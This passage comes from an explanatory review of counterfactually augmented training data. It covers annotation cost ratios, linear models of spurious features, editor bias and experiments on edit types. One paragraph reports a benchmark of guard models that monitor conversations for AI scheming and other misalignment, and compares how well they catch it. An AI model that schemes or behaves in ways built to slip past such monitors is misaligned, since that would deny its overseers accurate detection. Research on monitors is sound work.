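They also counted how varied the language in each training set was. The ordinary pairs contain about 60,200 different four-word sequences, the CAD pairs 42,500 and the seeds 21,500. Minimal edits necessarily add less new language than newly written sentences. The baseline therefore has as many pairs as CAD but much more varied language. It also describes much more varied situations, because the 8,300 CAD pairs all derive from 1,666 originals. These differences are consistent with the result, but the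 experiment did not vary diversity separately, so it isn't evidence that diversity was the cause.

### Yes/no questions and the price of an edit

Some researchers edited examples for a more practical reason, to get more training data for the same money. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, started from about 4,000 BoolQ questions. Crowd workers reworded each question to reverse its answer, adding or removing at most four terms. For example, a question about whether there will be a season 4 of a television series was changed to one about whether there was a season 3.

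The researchers also asked the workers to keep trying until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, which made many of the edits harder than a plain rewording. Other workers then answered the questions, and the researchers discarded any without an agreed answer. This left 17,323 questions in clusters of an original and its edited versions, averaging 4.3 questions each. Not every edit changes the answer, so this is a looser form of CAD than the film reviews.

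The central quantity is the cost ratio *r*, the price of an edited question divided by the price of a new one. If a new question costs one unit, a cluster of *c* questions costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*: one unit for the original and *r* for each edit. The budget *b* for *C* clusters is then:

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on subsets of the data with different budgets, cluster sizes and cost ratios. They tested it on ordinary BoolQ questions and the 339 expert edits in the BoolQ contrast set. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset.

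At a cost ratio of 1, a budget of 3,700 units covers 3,700 questions, however they are grouped. Using clusters of up to four questions instead of one made no difference on two of the three tests. This is in effect a size-matched comparison, and its result was similar to the one on MNLI. When edits were free, larger clusters improved the results because each edit added to the total amount of data.

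In between, the researchers fixed the budget at 1,500 units and compared clusters of four with single questions. Clusters did better when the cost ratio was 0.6 or lower. At 0.33, the gain was about 10% on the contrast set and 5% on MultiRC. The gain at 0.6 is less clear, since the abstract gives 9% for the contrast set and 4.5% for MultiRC, while the graph's caption gives 3 to 5%.

An appendix compares models trained on two complete datasets, the 9,727 training questions in clusters and BoolQ's own training set of 9,427. Models trained on the edited data scored higher on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%), but slightly lower on the contrast set (69.3% against 71.1%) and much lower on ordinary BoolQ questions (78.6% against 86.1%). The MultiRC difference is 16 questions out of 260. Joshi and He, who trained on the same edited questions and also tested on a part of MultiRC, found that CAD performed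 as well as ordinary data at about 1,000 examples and worse with more. It is therefore uncertain whether edited data has an OOD advantage on this task when the amount of data is equal.

### One budget at four prices

Suppose a team has $900, a new question costs $0.60, and an edit costs $0.20. The team can buy 1,500 new questions, or it can buy clusters of one new question and three edits. Each cluster costs $0.60 + 3 × $0.20 = $1.20, so the team can buy 750 clusters, which contain 3,000 questions.

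| Price of an edit | Cost ratio | Price of a cluster | Clusters | Questions | Value per question needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.33 | $1.20 | 750 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| $0.36 | 0.6 | $1.68 | 535 | 2,140 | 0.70 |
| $0.60 | 1 | $2.40 | 375 | 1,500 | 1.00 |
| $1.20 | 2 | $4.20 | 214 | 856 | 1.75 |

The last column is the 1,500 ordinary questions divided by the number of questions in clusters. This is how many ordinary questions a clustered question must be worth as training data for the two purchases to be equally good. At $0.20, clusters are the better purchase even if each of their questions is worth only slightly more than half an ordinary one. At $1.20, each must be worth 1.75 ordinary questions, and nothing in the BoolQ or MNLI results suggests a value that high.

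A team that finds clustered and ordinary questions equally useful should therefore buy edits at $0.20 and refuse them at $1.20, even though the quality of the models and data is the same in both cases.

### What editing costs in practice

The ratio of 0.33 is partly a guess. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edited question, but the $0.60 for a new one is their estimate of what a typical question-writing task might cost. They also assume that somebody is paid to write the question, which they acknowledge isn't true of datasets that start from existing questions. Nobody was paid to write BoolQ's questions, for example, so the money went toward finding passages and having annotators answer the questions.

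In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured how long annotators took to produce examples by writing or editing. Nineteen professional annotators produced 8,500 inference examples under each of five procedures. The standard procedure, used for MNLI, gave them empty boxes for the three hypotheses. In two others, the boxes already contained a sentence to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise either way, although the researchers had expected the ready-made text to save time.

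This puts the cost ratio close to 1, at least for natural language inference. The measurement fits imperfectly because the annotators turned a premise into a hypothesis instead of reversing the label of a finished example, and they could delete the text they were given and start again.

Prices from other projects support the same conclusion. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paid $0.30 to $0.40 for each new hypothesis, aiming at a wage of $15 an hour. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision, or 1.6 to 2.2 times as much. Their inference tasks asked for two edits at a time, however, and if the $0.65 covered both, the ratio falls to between 0.8 and 1.1. Both ranges are well above 0.33, and the editors' hourly pay was probably lower, so equal wages would raise the ratio further. For inference data written by people, matching by cost therefore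 doesn't overturn the size-matched result against CAD.

Bowman and colleagues also found that the edited data contained fewer clues to the label. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 57.9% on the standard data and 40.4% on the data made by editing premises. But the edited data did not make better training data. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and then on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight other language tasks. The average score was 72.2 after the standard data, 69.6 after the edited premises, and 67.3 with no inference data. This measures transfer to new tasks, not OOD performance on the original task. On MNLI, models trained on the two kinds of edited data scored 79.8% and 82.6%, compared with 81.5% for the standard data.

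### Why the results differ

The three studies look less contradictory side by side.

| | Film reviews | Inference | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per original | 1 | 4 | About 3 |
| Main model | BERT | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| Main baseline | Equal number | Equal number | Equal budget |
| OOD test | Amazon, Twitter, Yelp | MNLI, 20,000 pairs | MultiRC, 260 questions |
| CAD against an equal number of ordinary examples | 3.6 to 5.1 points better with BERT | No better | Mixed |

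The choice of baseline explains why the study of yes/no questions sounds more favourable than the study of inference. Khashabi and colleagues emphasise the case where edits are cheaper than ordinary examples, but when the two cost the same, they find little difference in performance. Huang and colleagues cite this result as an earlier sign that edits bring little benefit once size and cost are equal. In both studies, edits also helped when added to the existing data.

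The film reviews are the main exception, since CAD beat an equal number of ordinary examples there. The choice of model may partly explain this. On inference, BERT trained on CAD matched its baseline while RoBERTa did worse than its own, and Joshi and He suggest that a model with more pretraining can already learn from ordinary data what the edits were meant to teach. The film-review results roughly fit this. Averaged over the three OOD tests, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM gained more than 12 points, BERT 4.3 and ELMo 1.7. But the SVM, which had no pretraining, gained only 4.5, so pretraining can't fully explain the differences.

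The model also cannot explain why the gain differs between tasks. BERT trained on edited pairs scored about four points higher on reviews, but only half a point higher on inference, than BERT trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. One plausible reason is that the words editors change in a film review, such as "great" and "worst", mean much the same in a review of a restaurant or a hairdryer, while the clues they neutralise, such as the genre, are useless there. Inference depends on many more kinds of relation between sentences, and the edits may cover too few of them.

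The structure of the data also made the inference comparison harder for CAD. The size-matched baseline has twice as many independent examples as the CAD set when each review has one edit, and five times as many when each inference pair has four. No study in this group varied the number of edits per original on both tasks, so it's unknown how much of the difference comes from this.

CAD's measured OOD gain also depends on which test sets count as OOD. BERT's score rose nine points on the edited film reviews, from 86.1% to 95.1%, but only about half as much on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, where the editors had no part in the test.

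### Equal-sized comparisons since 2020

*CORE* (2022), a later paper that presents a way to generate edited examples automatically, includes a size-matched baseline that adds the same number of ordinary examples from the same domain.

Kehelella and Dutta (2026) ran a comparison in *COFFEQA* with newer models and very small training sets. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, on questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini edited the passages so that a different answer became correct. For a budget of *k* examples, from 16 to 256, the CAD model got *k*/2 originals and *k*/2 edited versions, while the baseline got *k* originals.

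Averaged over three out-of-distribution datasets and all training budgets, CAD raised F1 from 53.4 to 54.5 for a small T5 model and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model released in 2024. But with only 16 training examples, where edits might seem most useful, Qwen2.5 did better on all three datasets when trained on originals alone, averaging 58.9 against 58.1 with CAD.

The baseline was also weaker than it could have been. It used the *k* originals on which the large model was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta themselves show that such borderline examples work poorly for distillation. A random sample of originals would have been a stricter test and might have reversed the result, since the gains were about one point or less.

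## Linear models of when edited pairs help and when they hurt

Edited pairs beat an equal number of ordinary examples on film reviews, but not on natural language inference. Two small models based on linear regression explain part of this difference. Linear regression predicts the label from a weighted sum of features, using the weights that give the smallest average squared error. The first model shows how a classifier comes to rely on a spurious feature and why edits can prevent this. In the second, a classifier trained on edits that change only some of the robust features can do worse than one trained without edits.

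### How noise shifts weight onto a spurious feature

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, reduce a text to two numbers. In a film review, *x*₁ could be the wording that expresses the verdict and *x*₂ the genre. The two are correlated because they share a hidden cause *z*. Low budgets, for example, might make a film more likely to be a horror film and also more likely to be bad. Only *x*₁ affects the label *y*, which here is a number, such as how favourable the review is. With every coefficient set to 1, the model is:

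*z* = *u*₀
*x*₁ = *z* + *u*₁
*x*₂ = *z* + *u*₂
*y* = *x*₁ + *u*₃

Each *u* is independent random variation with mean 0 and variance 1. It follows that *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have variance 2 and that their covariance is 1. The covariance with *y* is 2 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂, so genre does predict the verdict. The regression weight on *x*₁ is:

β₁ = [Var(*x*₂) Cov(*x*₁, *y*) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) Cov(*x*₂, *y*)] / [Var(*x*₁) Var(*x*₂) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)²]

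Swapping the subscripts 1 and 2 gives the formula for β₂. Here β₁ = (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (2 × 2 − 1) = 1 and β₂ = (2 × 1 − 1 × 2) / 3 = 0. The regression gives genre no weight because *x*₁ already contains all the information genre has about the verdict.

Now suppose the regression is fitted to a noisy version of *x*₁, with added noise of variance 1. The variance of this feature rises from 2 to 3, while the covariances stay the same. The weights become β₁ = (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (3 × 2 − 1) = 0.6 and β₂ = (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) / 5 = 0.2. Genre now helps, because it carries some information about the part of *x*₁ that the noise hides. With a noise variance of 3, both weights are 1/3. As the noise variance grows without limit, β₁ approaches 0 and β₂ approaches 0.5.

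Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement noise, even though the words of a review are observed exactly. For instance, a classifier that can't detect faint praise would rely more on genre.

Using genre lowers the error on an ordinary test set, where the data resemble the training data. The weights (0.6, 0.2) give an average squared error of 1.60 there, compared with 1.67 for the best predictor that uses only the noisy *x*₁. In a new data source, their error rises to 1.76 if genre has no connection with the verdict, and to 1.92 if the connection reverses. The predictor without genre stays at 1.67 in both cases.

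### Why changing the causal feature cuts the link

Genre and verdict are connected only by the hidden cause, which affects *x*₂ directly and *y* through *x*₁. If an experimenter sets *x*₁ at random, as drug trials assign treatments, the hidden cause no longer influences *x*₁, so *x*₂ has no covariance with *x*₁ or *y*. Both terms in the numerator of β₂ are then zero, however noisy the measurement of *x*₁ is. If *x*₁ keeps its variance of 2, the weights are (0.67, 0).

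Editing has nearly the same effect as setting the verdict at random, because each text appears once with each label and its genre stays the same. If an edit turns *x*₁ into −*x*₁, the covariance between *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1 in the originals, −1 in the edited versions and 0 in the combined set. The same cancellation occurs in the 100 "horror" reviews.

The causal arrows could also run the other way, since a reviewer's opinion causes the words of the review. In this model, which Kaushik and colleagues call anticausal, the words are an imperfect sign of the opinion, so the regression uses genre even without measurement noise. With all coefficients and variances equal to 1, the weights are 0.625 on the words and 0.125 on genre. The editor's job is then to write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion, which also breaks the link between genre and label.

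### Replacing words with noise

The theory can be tested by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the words that editors change correspond to *x*₁, replacing them should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and hurt its performance most on other kinds of text. Replacing the remaining words should have the opposite effect. In the linear model, adding noise of variance 5 to *x*₂ moves the weights from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.65, 0.05).

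Kaushik and colleagues tried this on the 1,700 original IMDb reviews. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each group and repeated each setting five times. The table gives the percentage accuracy at 0% and 100% replacement.

| Classifier | Words replaced in training | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| SVM | All edited words | 76.7 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
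| SVM | All other words | 78.0 | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 83.7 | 76.2 |
| BERT | All edited words | 69.0 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| BERT | All other words | 71.3 | 70.1 | 61.8 |

Without the edited words, the SVM lost about 11 points on IMDb and 28.4 on Yelp (the paper's main text says 28.7). Without the other words, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. The SVM's starting score on IMDb is well above the 80.0% in the first study of these reviews, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

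The losses from replacing the edited words are weak evidence for the theory, since removing "great" and "awful" would hurt a sentiment classifier under almost any theory. The gain on Yelp is stronger evidence, because the SVM classified restaurant reviews slightly more accurately after training without the unedited words, even though those words make up most of a typical review.

BERT's results only partly fit the prediction. It gained 1 to 2 points on Yelp when random words replaced 10 to 30% of the unedited words, but lost 13.6 points when random words replaced all of them. This may be because BERT represents each word using its context, and a few sentiment words scattered among random ones provide little context.

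The SVM trained without the edited words scored 17.1% on edited test reviews, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the unchanged words were still associated with the reviews' original sentiment. On Yelp, where half the test reviews were positive, the same words barely helped predict sentiment. This suggests that the editors had changed most of the words that signal sentiment in both film and restaurant reviews.

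This pattern did not appear when Kaushik and colleagues chose the words automatically, by taking those with the highest attention weights in a neural network. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell to 75.9% without those words and to 74.4% without the rest.

They also ran a version for natural language inference, using words that people had marked as the reason for the label. Removing the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on one MNLI test set from 75.6% to 53.3%, while removing the unmarked words lowered it to 70.8%. This comparison is less informative because many of the selected sentence pairs had more marked than unmarked words.

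### Complete edits recover the robust model

The first model has a single causal feature, so an edit either changes it or doesn't. Joshi and He allow for several. In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each text has a list of robust features *x*ᵣ and a list of spurious features *x*ₛ. Given the label, both follow normal distributions:

*x*ᵣ ~ N(*y*μᵣ, *I*) and *x*ₛ ~ N(*y*μₛ, *I*)

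Every feature thus has variance 1 around a mean that changes sign with the label. The vectors μᵣ and μₛ determine how strongly the features separate the two classes, and Joshi and He set the length of both to 1.

The total evidence is *r* = μᵣ·*x*ᵣ from the robust features and *s* = μₛ·*x*ₛ from the spurious features. With unlimited ordinary data, the regression weights solve E[*xx*ᵀ]*w* = E[*xy*]. The solution is *w* = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²) = μ/3, where μ is μᵣ and μₛ joined into one vector, so the ordinary model's output is (*r* + *s*)/3. It gives both kinds of evidence the same weight because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The ideal robust model uses only *x*ᵣ, and its output is *r*/2.

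A complete edit shifts every robust feature to the average for the other class and leaves the spurious features alone. In the original texts, the average of *x*ₛ times the label is μₛ. In the edited texts, *x*ₛ is the same but the label is reversed, so the average is −μₛ. The two averages cancel in the combined data, as do the correlations between *x*ₛ and *x*ᵣ, so regression gives *r*/2, which is the robust model. The editors must change every robust feature, but they don't need to identify the spurious ones.

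### Incomplete edits make robust features look spurious

Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the pizza example reverses the label but leaves "two" in place. Because "two" then appears once with each label, a classifier trained only on this pair gets no signal from the word, even though the number of children is as relevant to the label as what they are doing.

In the linear model, suppose editors change one group of robust features, *x*ᵣ₁, and leave the other group, *x*ᵣ₂, unchanged. Let *m* be the squared length of μᵣ₁. Since μᵣ has length 1, *m* is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. The correlation between *x*ᵣ₂ and the label cancels, as it does for *x*ₛ, so the regression gives *x*ᵣ₂ and *x*ₛ zero weight. The model's output is *a*/(1 + *m*), where *a* = μᵣ₁·*x*ᵣ₁ is the evidence from the edited features.

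Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the robust model's, measured on test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. For the ordinary model, the difference is *r*/2 − (*r* + *s*)/3 = *r*/6 − *s*/3. On this test data, *r*² averages 2, *s*² averages 1, and *r* and *s* are independent, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

For the model trained on incomplete edits, the error is:

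E[(*r*/2 − *a*/(1 + *m*))²] = E[*r*²]/4 − E[*ra*]/(1 + *m*) + E[*a*²]/(1 + *m*)²

Substituting E[*r*²] = 2, E[*ra*] = 2*m* and E[*a*²] = *m*(1 + *m*) gives:

1/2 − 2*m*/(1 + *m*) + *m*/(1 + *m*) = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*))

This is greater than 1/6 when *m* is less than 1/2, so incomplete edits do more harm than good if they cover less than half of the robust signal.

Joshi and He give a different threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because of how their appendix proof computes E[*ra*]. The robust evidence *r* is the sum of *a* and the unedited evidence *b*, so E[*ra*] = E[*a*²] + E[*ab*]. The proof sets E[*ab*] to zero, but *a* and *b* are independent only once the label is known. Both tend to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1, so E[*ab*] = *m*(1 − *m*). Omitting this term changes the middle term of the error from 2*m*/(1 + *m*) to *m*, which changes the threshold.

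| Training data | Error, calculated directly | Error, by the printed formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits covering 25% of the robust signal | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
| Edits covering 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76.0% |
| Edits covering 75% | 0.071 | 0.179 | 80.7% |
| Complete edits | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

Squared distance from the robust model doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, so the accuracy column gives the share of test texts for which the model's output has the correct sign. Accuracy is Φ(1/√2) without edits and Φ(√*m*) with them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two are again equal at *m* = 1/2.

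A separate analysis leads to the same threshold. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) use Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates two classes. They compare each classifier with the robust one by taking the cosine of the angle between their directions. With Joshi and He's numbers, the cosine is √*m* after incomplete edits and 1/√2 without edits. Joshi and He's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, but fewer incomplete edits are harmful than their paper implies.

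The threshold of 1/2 holds only when the spurious signal is exactly as strong as the robust one in training. If the squared length of μₛ is *S* instead of 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + *S*). Edits must therefore cover 80% of the robust signal to be worthwhile when the shortcut is weak (*S* = 0.25), but only 20% when it is strong (*S* = 4).

Whether edited pairs help also depends on the test data. If the spurious link reverses completely, the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 50%, and even very incomplete edits are an improvement. But if half of the link survives, the ordinary model's accuracy is 85.6%, higher than even the robust model's 84.1%. Kaushik and colleagues give a realistic example, in which an association between genre and sentiment in book reviews may be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks.

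Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between film reviews and inference to how much of the relevant wording the edits cover. Two results fit this account. Yelp scores were near chance after training without the edited words, and in Joshi and He's experiments on real text, training on one edit type often failed to help with others. But nobody has measured *m* for a real dataset, so the explanation is still a plausible guess.

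### Counterfactual invariance

A related line of theory starts from what a model should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a property *Z* that should not affect a prediction, such as the genre of a film. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else were the same. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*:

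*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*))

Invariance can't be the only requirement, because a predictor that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which include most contrast sets.

Few datasets contain the same text with different values of *Z*, so Veitch and colleagues look for signs of invariance in ordinary data. The right sign depends on the direction of causation. When opinions cause the text, as in film reviews, an invariant predictor's output must be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same true verdict, but it can be related to genre overall. For example, if 80% of horror reviews are negative, a perfect predictor will call 80% of them negative.

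The rule changes when the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose that book reviews tend to be both more positive and more popular with voters. Product type is then a common cause that links sentiment to helpfulness, and an invariant predictor's output must be unrelated to sentiment overall.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one rule or the other. In one experiment, they attached artificial markers to "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the markers partly predicted the star rating. Switching the markers changed 1.4% of predictions with the correct penalty and 2.8% with the best version of the wrong one. In a test on real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the property it was supposed to ignore.

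They also prove a guarantee for new data in which only the strength of the spurious link changes, while the causes and label proportions stay the same. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on the new data. A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better, since invariance can mean discarding useful information.

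Label-preserving edits avoid the problem of incomplete edits, at least in Joshi and He's model. If editors reverse the spurious features and keep the label, the correlation between *x*ₛ and the label cancels, but every robust feature stays correlated with the label. Regression again recovers the robust model. For this to work, editors must know every spurious feature, whereas for label-flipping edits they must know every robust one. A team that knows the spurious features well but not everything that determines the label would do better with label-preserving edits.

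### When the editor guesses the context

Even with a complete list, an editor can misread the text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study label-preserving edits by an editor who assumes the most likely context for each text and ignores the others. In their example, the task is to predict whether a review is helpful, and the prediction should not depend on whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward. The rest are sarcastic, and they write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about ones they like.

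The editor assumes that a positive review is sincere and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the version with the opposite opinion should have been neutral. The training data then contain no neutral version of that review, so training does not prevent the model from treating neutral reviews differently.

For example, let *X* = *Z* + 2*U*, where *Z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and *U* is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An *X* of 1 could come from *Z* = 1 and *U* = 0, or from *Z* = −1 and *U* = 1, which is twice as likely. The editor assumes the likelier case, changes *Z* to 1 and gets *X* = 3. Likewise, the editor changes −1 to −3. Training on these pairs teaches the model to treat 1 like 3 and −1 like −3, but not to treat 1 like −1. But changing *Z* does move *X* between 1 and −1 whenever *U* is 0, which is a fifth of the time.

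Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors all the likely contexts, or a random sample of them. They offer a proof and examples rather than an experiment, so it's unclear how often this matters in practice. Feder and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about what an edit should change. An editor turning American into British English will change "colors" to "colours", but might not change "congress" to "parliament".

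### What linear Gaussian models cannot show

Both regression models give each feature a fixed weight, whatever the other features are, but language rarely works this way. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in complex language tasks, no single feature should reveal the label by itself. "Amazing" may be praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. If "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" are equally common, then "not" appears equally often in praise and criticism, and so does "good". A linear model that counts these words learns nothing, while a model that can combine them gets every case right. Joshi and He's division into robust and spurious features also fails here, since a word's meaning depends on its neighbours.

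The linear models leave out pretraining. A regression's weights depend only on its training data, so when an edit cancels a feature's correlation with the label, the weight on that feature is zero. A large language model has already learned from other text what "two" and "three" mean, and a few thousand edited pairs may not make it ignore them. Or it may already have learned what the edits are meant to teach. The linear theory can't predict which effect is larger, or whether either matters in the strongest current models. Kaushik and colleagues, Joshi and He, and Veitch and colleagues all ran the experiments accompanying their theories on models of the BERT generation.

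Joshi and He's calculation also assumes unlimited data. It describes the rule a model would eventually learn but not how many examples the model needs to learn it, so it can't settle the size-matched comparison.

Joshi and He's linear model assumes that an edit changes only robust features, so it can't introduce a new shortcut or strengthen an old one. Real edits can do both, because people tend to reuse the same words to express the new label. The model can therefore explain why training on CAD might miss robust features, but not why training on CAD made inference models worse at handling negation than training on the original examples alone.

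## What the human edits covered and what bias they added

Edited pairs can fail if the editors change too few of the features that determine the label, or if their edits add new clues to the label. Joshi and He looked for both problems in the edited inference pairs and yes/no questions. Other researchers examined the wording of the edits, or the mistakes of models trained on them.

### Six types of edit

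Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six types. The counts below include both the originals and their edited versions.

| Edit type | What changes | Example | Inference | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation word | "Not" added or removed | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | A number word | "Many" becomes "three" | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | A few words, with the parts of speech unchanged | "Swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
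| Insertion | Words added, none removed | "The man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Words removed, none added | "The lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | A short phrase, with the rest of the sentence unchanged | "Saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

Lexical, insertion and resemantic edits make up 84% of the inference examples, and negation and quantifier edits only 8%.

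The edit types describe an edit's form rather than its meaning. Replacing "man" with "woman" and replacing "running" with "swimming" are both lexical edits, although the first changes who is in the scene and the second changes what they are doing. An edit type therefore corresponds only roughly to a robust feature in the linear model.

### Training on one type and testing on the others

If incomplete edits make unedited features look spurious, as the linear model predicts, training on one edit type should hurt performance on the others. Joshi and He tested this by training a RoBERTa model on each of three sets of 1,400 inference examples. Each set contained 700 original SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, and each used a different edit type. The other three edit types had too few examples to train on. The baseline was a RoBERTa model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set contained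 original pairs and their edits of a single type.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

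*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.*

The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negations, where the baseline scored 69.3%. Training on lexical edits also raised scores on that type and lowered them on the other five. Training on resemantic edits transferred best, probably because the category is broad. For example, replacing a phrase can do most of what replacing a word does.

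The negation test has only 80 examples, so the 14-point drop is about 11 examples. But the model trained on insertions also lost 6 to 8 points on the lexical, resemantic and quantifier tests, which have 206 to 640 examples each.

The baseline is a bigger concern, because it came from a single sample of SNLI that turned out to be unusually good. In an appendix, Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five samples and also tried a larger training set of 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits of one type. The next table shows how much accuracy changed when insertions replaced some of the ordinary pairs.

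| Test on | 1,400 examples, one sample | 1,400 examples, five samples | 7,000 examples, 10% edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | −7.3 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| Resemantic | −6.2 | −2.1 | +0.7 |
| Quantifier | −8.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Negation | −14.3 | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| Deletion | +4.0 | +5.2 | +0.6 |

With five samples, insertions still hurt performance on negations, but their other losses shrank. Lexical edits, which had lowered accuracy on all five other types in the first experiment, raised it on all five in the repeat, by 1 to 3 points. Resemantic edits also beat the baseline on every other type. Of the three edit types, the prediction therefore holds clearly only for insertions.

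In the larger training set, even insertions did no harm. Joshi and He suggest that the many ordinary pairs kept the model from overfitting to one kind of edit. Adding a narrow set of edits to a much larger ordinary dataset probably does little harm, but the benefit is small too, since insertions raised accuracy on their own type by less than a point.

The experiment on yes/no questions had a similar design. Models trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of one type. Lexical edits raised accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4% on lexical tests and from 69.0% to 80.8% on resemantic tests. Lexical edits also added almost 10 points on quantifiers and insertions, but less than 2 on negations. Training on negations lowered accuracy on lexical and resemantic tests by 2 to 3 points, about the size of the variation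 between runs.

Some of this transfer may come from familiarity with edited text. The tests used types of edit not seen in training, but they came from the same data collection as the training edits. MNLI is a better test of whether the training helps on other data because nobody edited its examples.

### More edit types, more data and more pretraining

For the MNLI test, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions alone and added one edit type at a time. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and with all six the model did better than one trained on ordinary pairs.

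This supports the view that edits help more when they are varied, but the experiment started with insertions, which transferred worst, so replacing some of them with almost any other type might have raised accuracy. Starting with resemantic edits would have been a harder test of whether variety helps.

More variety does not always help in other settings either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which read conversations and flag misaligned behaviour by an AI system. It compared one guard model trained on six additional datasets with six guard models each trained on one of them. The single model caught more cases of scheming than the other six did between them, but for some other kinds of misbehaviour the extra variety made little difference or reduced the number of cases caught.

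The effect of CAD also depended on the amount of data. On MNLI, CAD lost its advantage at about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy with ordinary data kept rising while accuracy with CAD levelled off. On yes/no questions, adding more CAD lowered the OOD score. Joshi and He think new edits mostly repeated the types already in the dataset, whereas new ordinary examples kept adding new robust features. Another possible explanation is that a CAD set contains fewer independent situations than an ordinary set of the same size.

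Pretraining may matter as well, since training on CAD lowered RoBERTa's MNLI score by 3.8 points but did not lower the score of BERT, which had less pretraining, although two models are not much evidence for a trend. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of data. RoBERTa with the worse training set still scored about 10 points higher than BERT with either.

### How editors strengthened the negation clue

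To find out why CAD made models worse at negation, Joshi and He counted the labels of examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Most of these examples were labeled as contradictions in the original pairs, and the share was higher after editing.

Models trained on CAD learned the stronger association between negation words and contradiction, and this showed on natural sentences as well as on the artificial stress test with "and false is not true". Joshi and He selected MNLI examples in which the hypothesis contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy on these was 63.3% with ordinary pairs and 55.7% with CAD, a drop about as large as on the stress test. Results varied by around 4 points between runs, so neither drop is very precise, but both are in the same direction and agree with Huang and colleagues' stress test results.

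The words that editors inserted suggest where the bias came from. Kaushik and colleagues list the ten most common insertions for each change of label. "No" is on both lists for hypotheses that editors turned into contradictions, and on none of the others. Editors could also remove a contradiction by removing the negation, as when one changed "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses".

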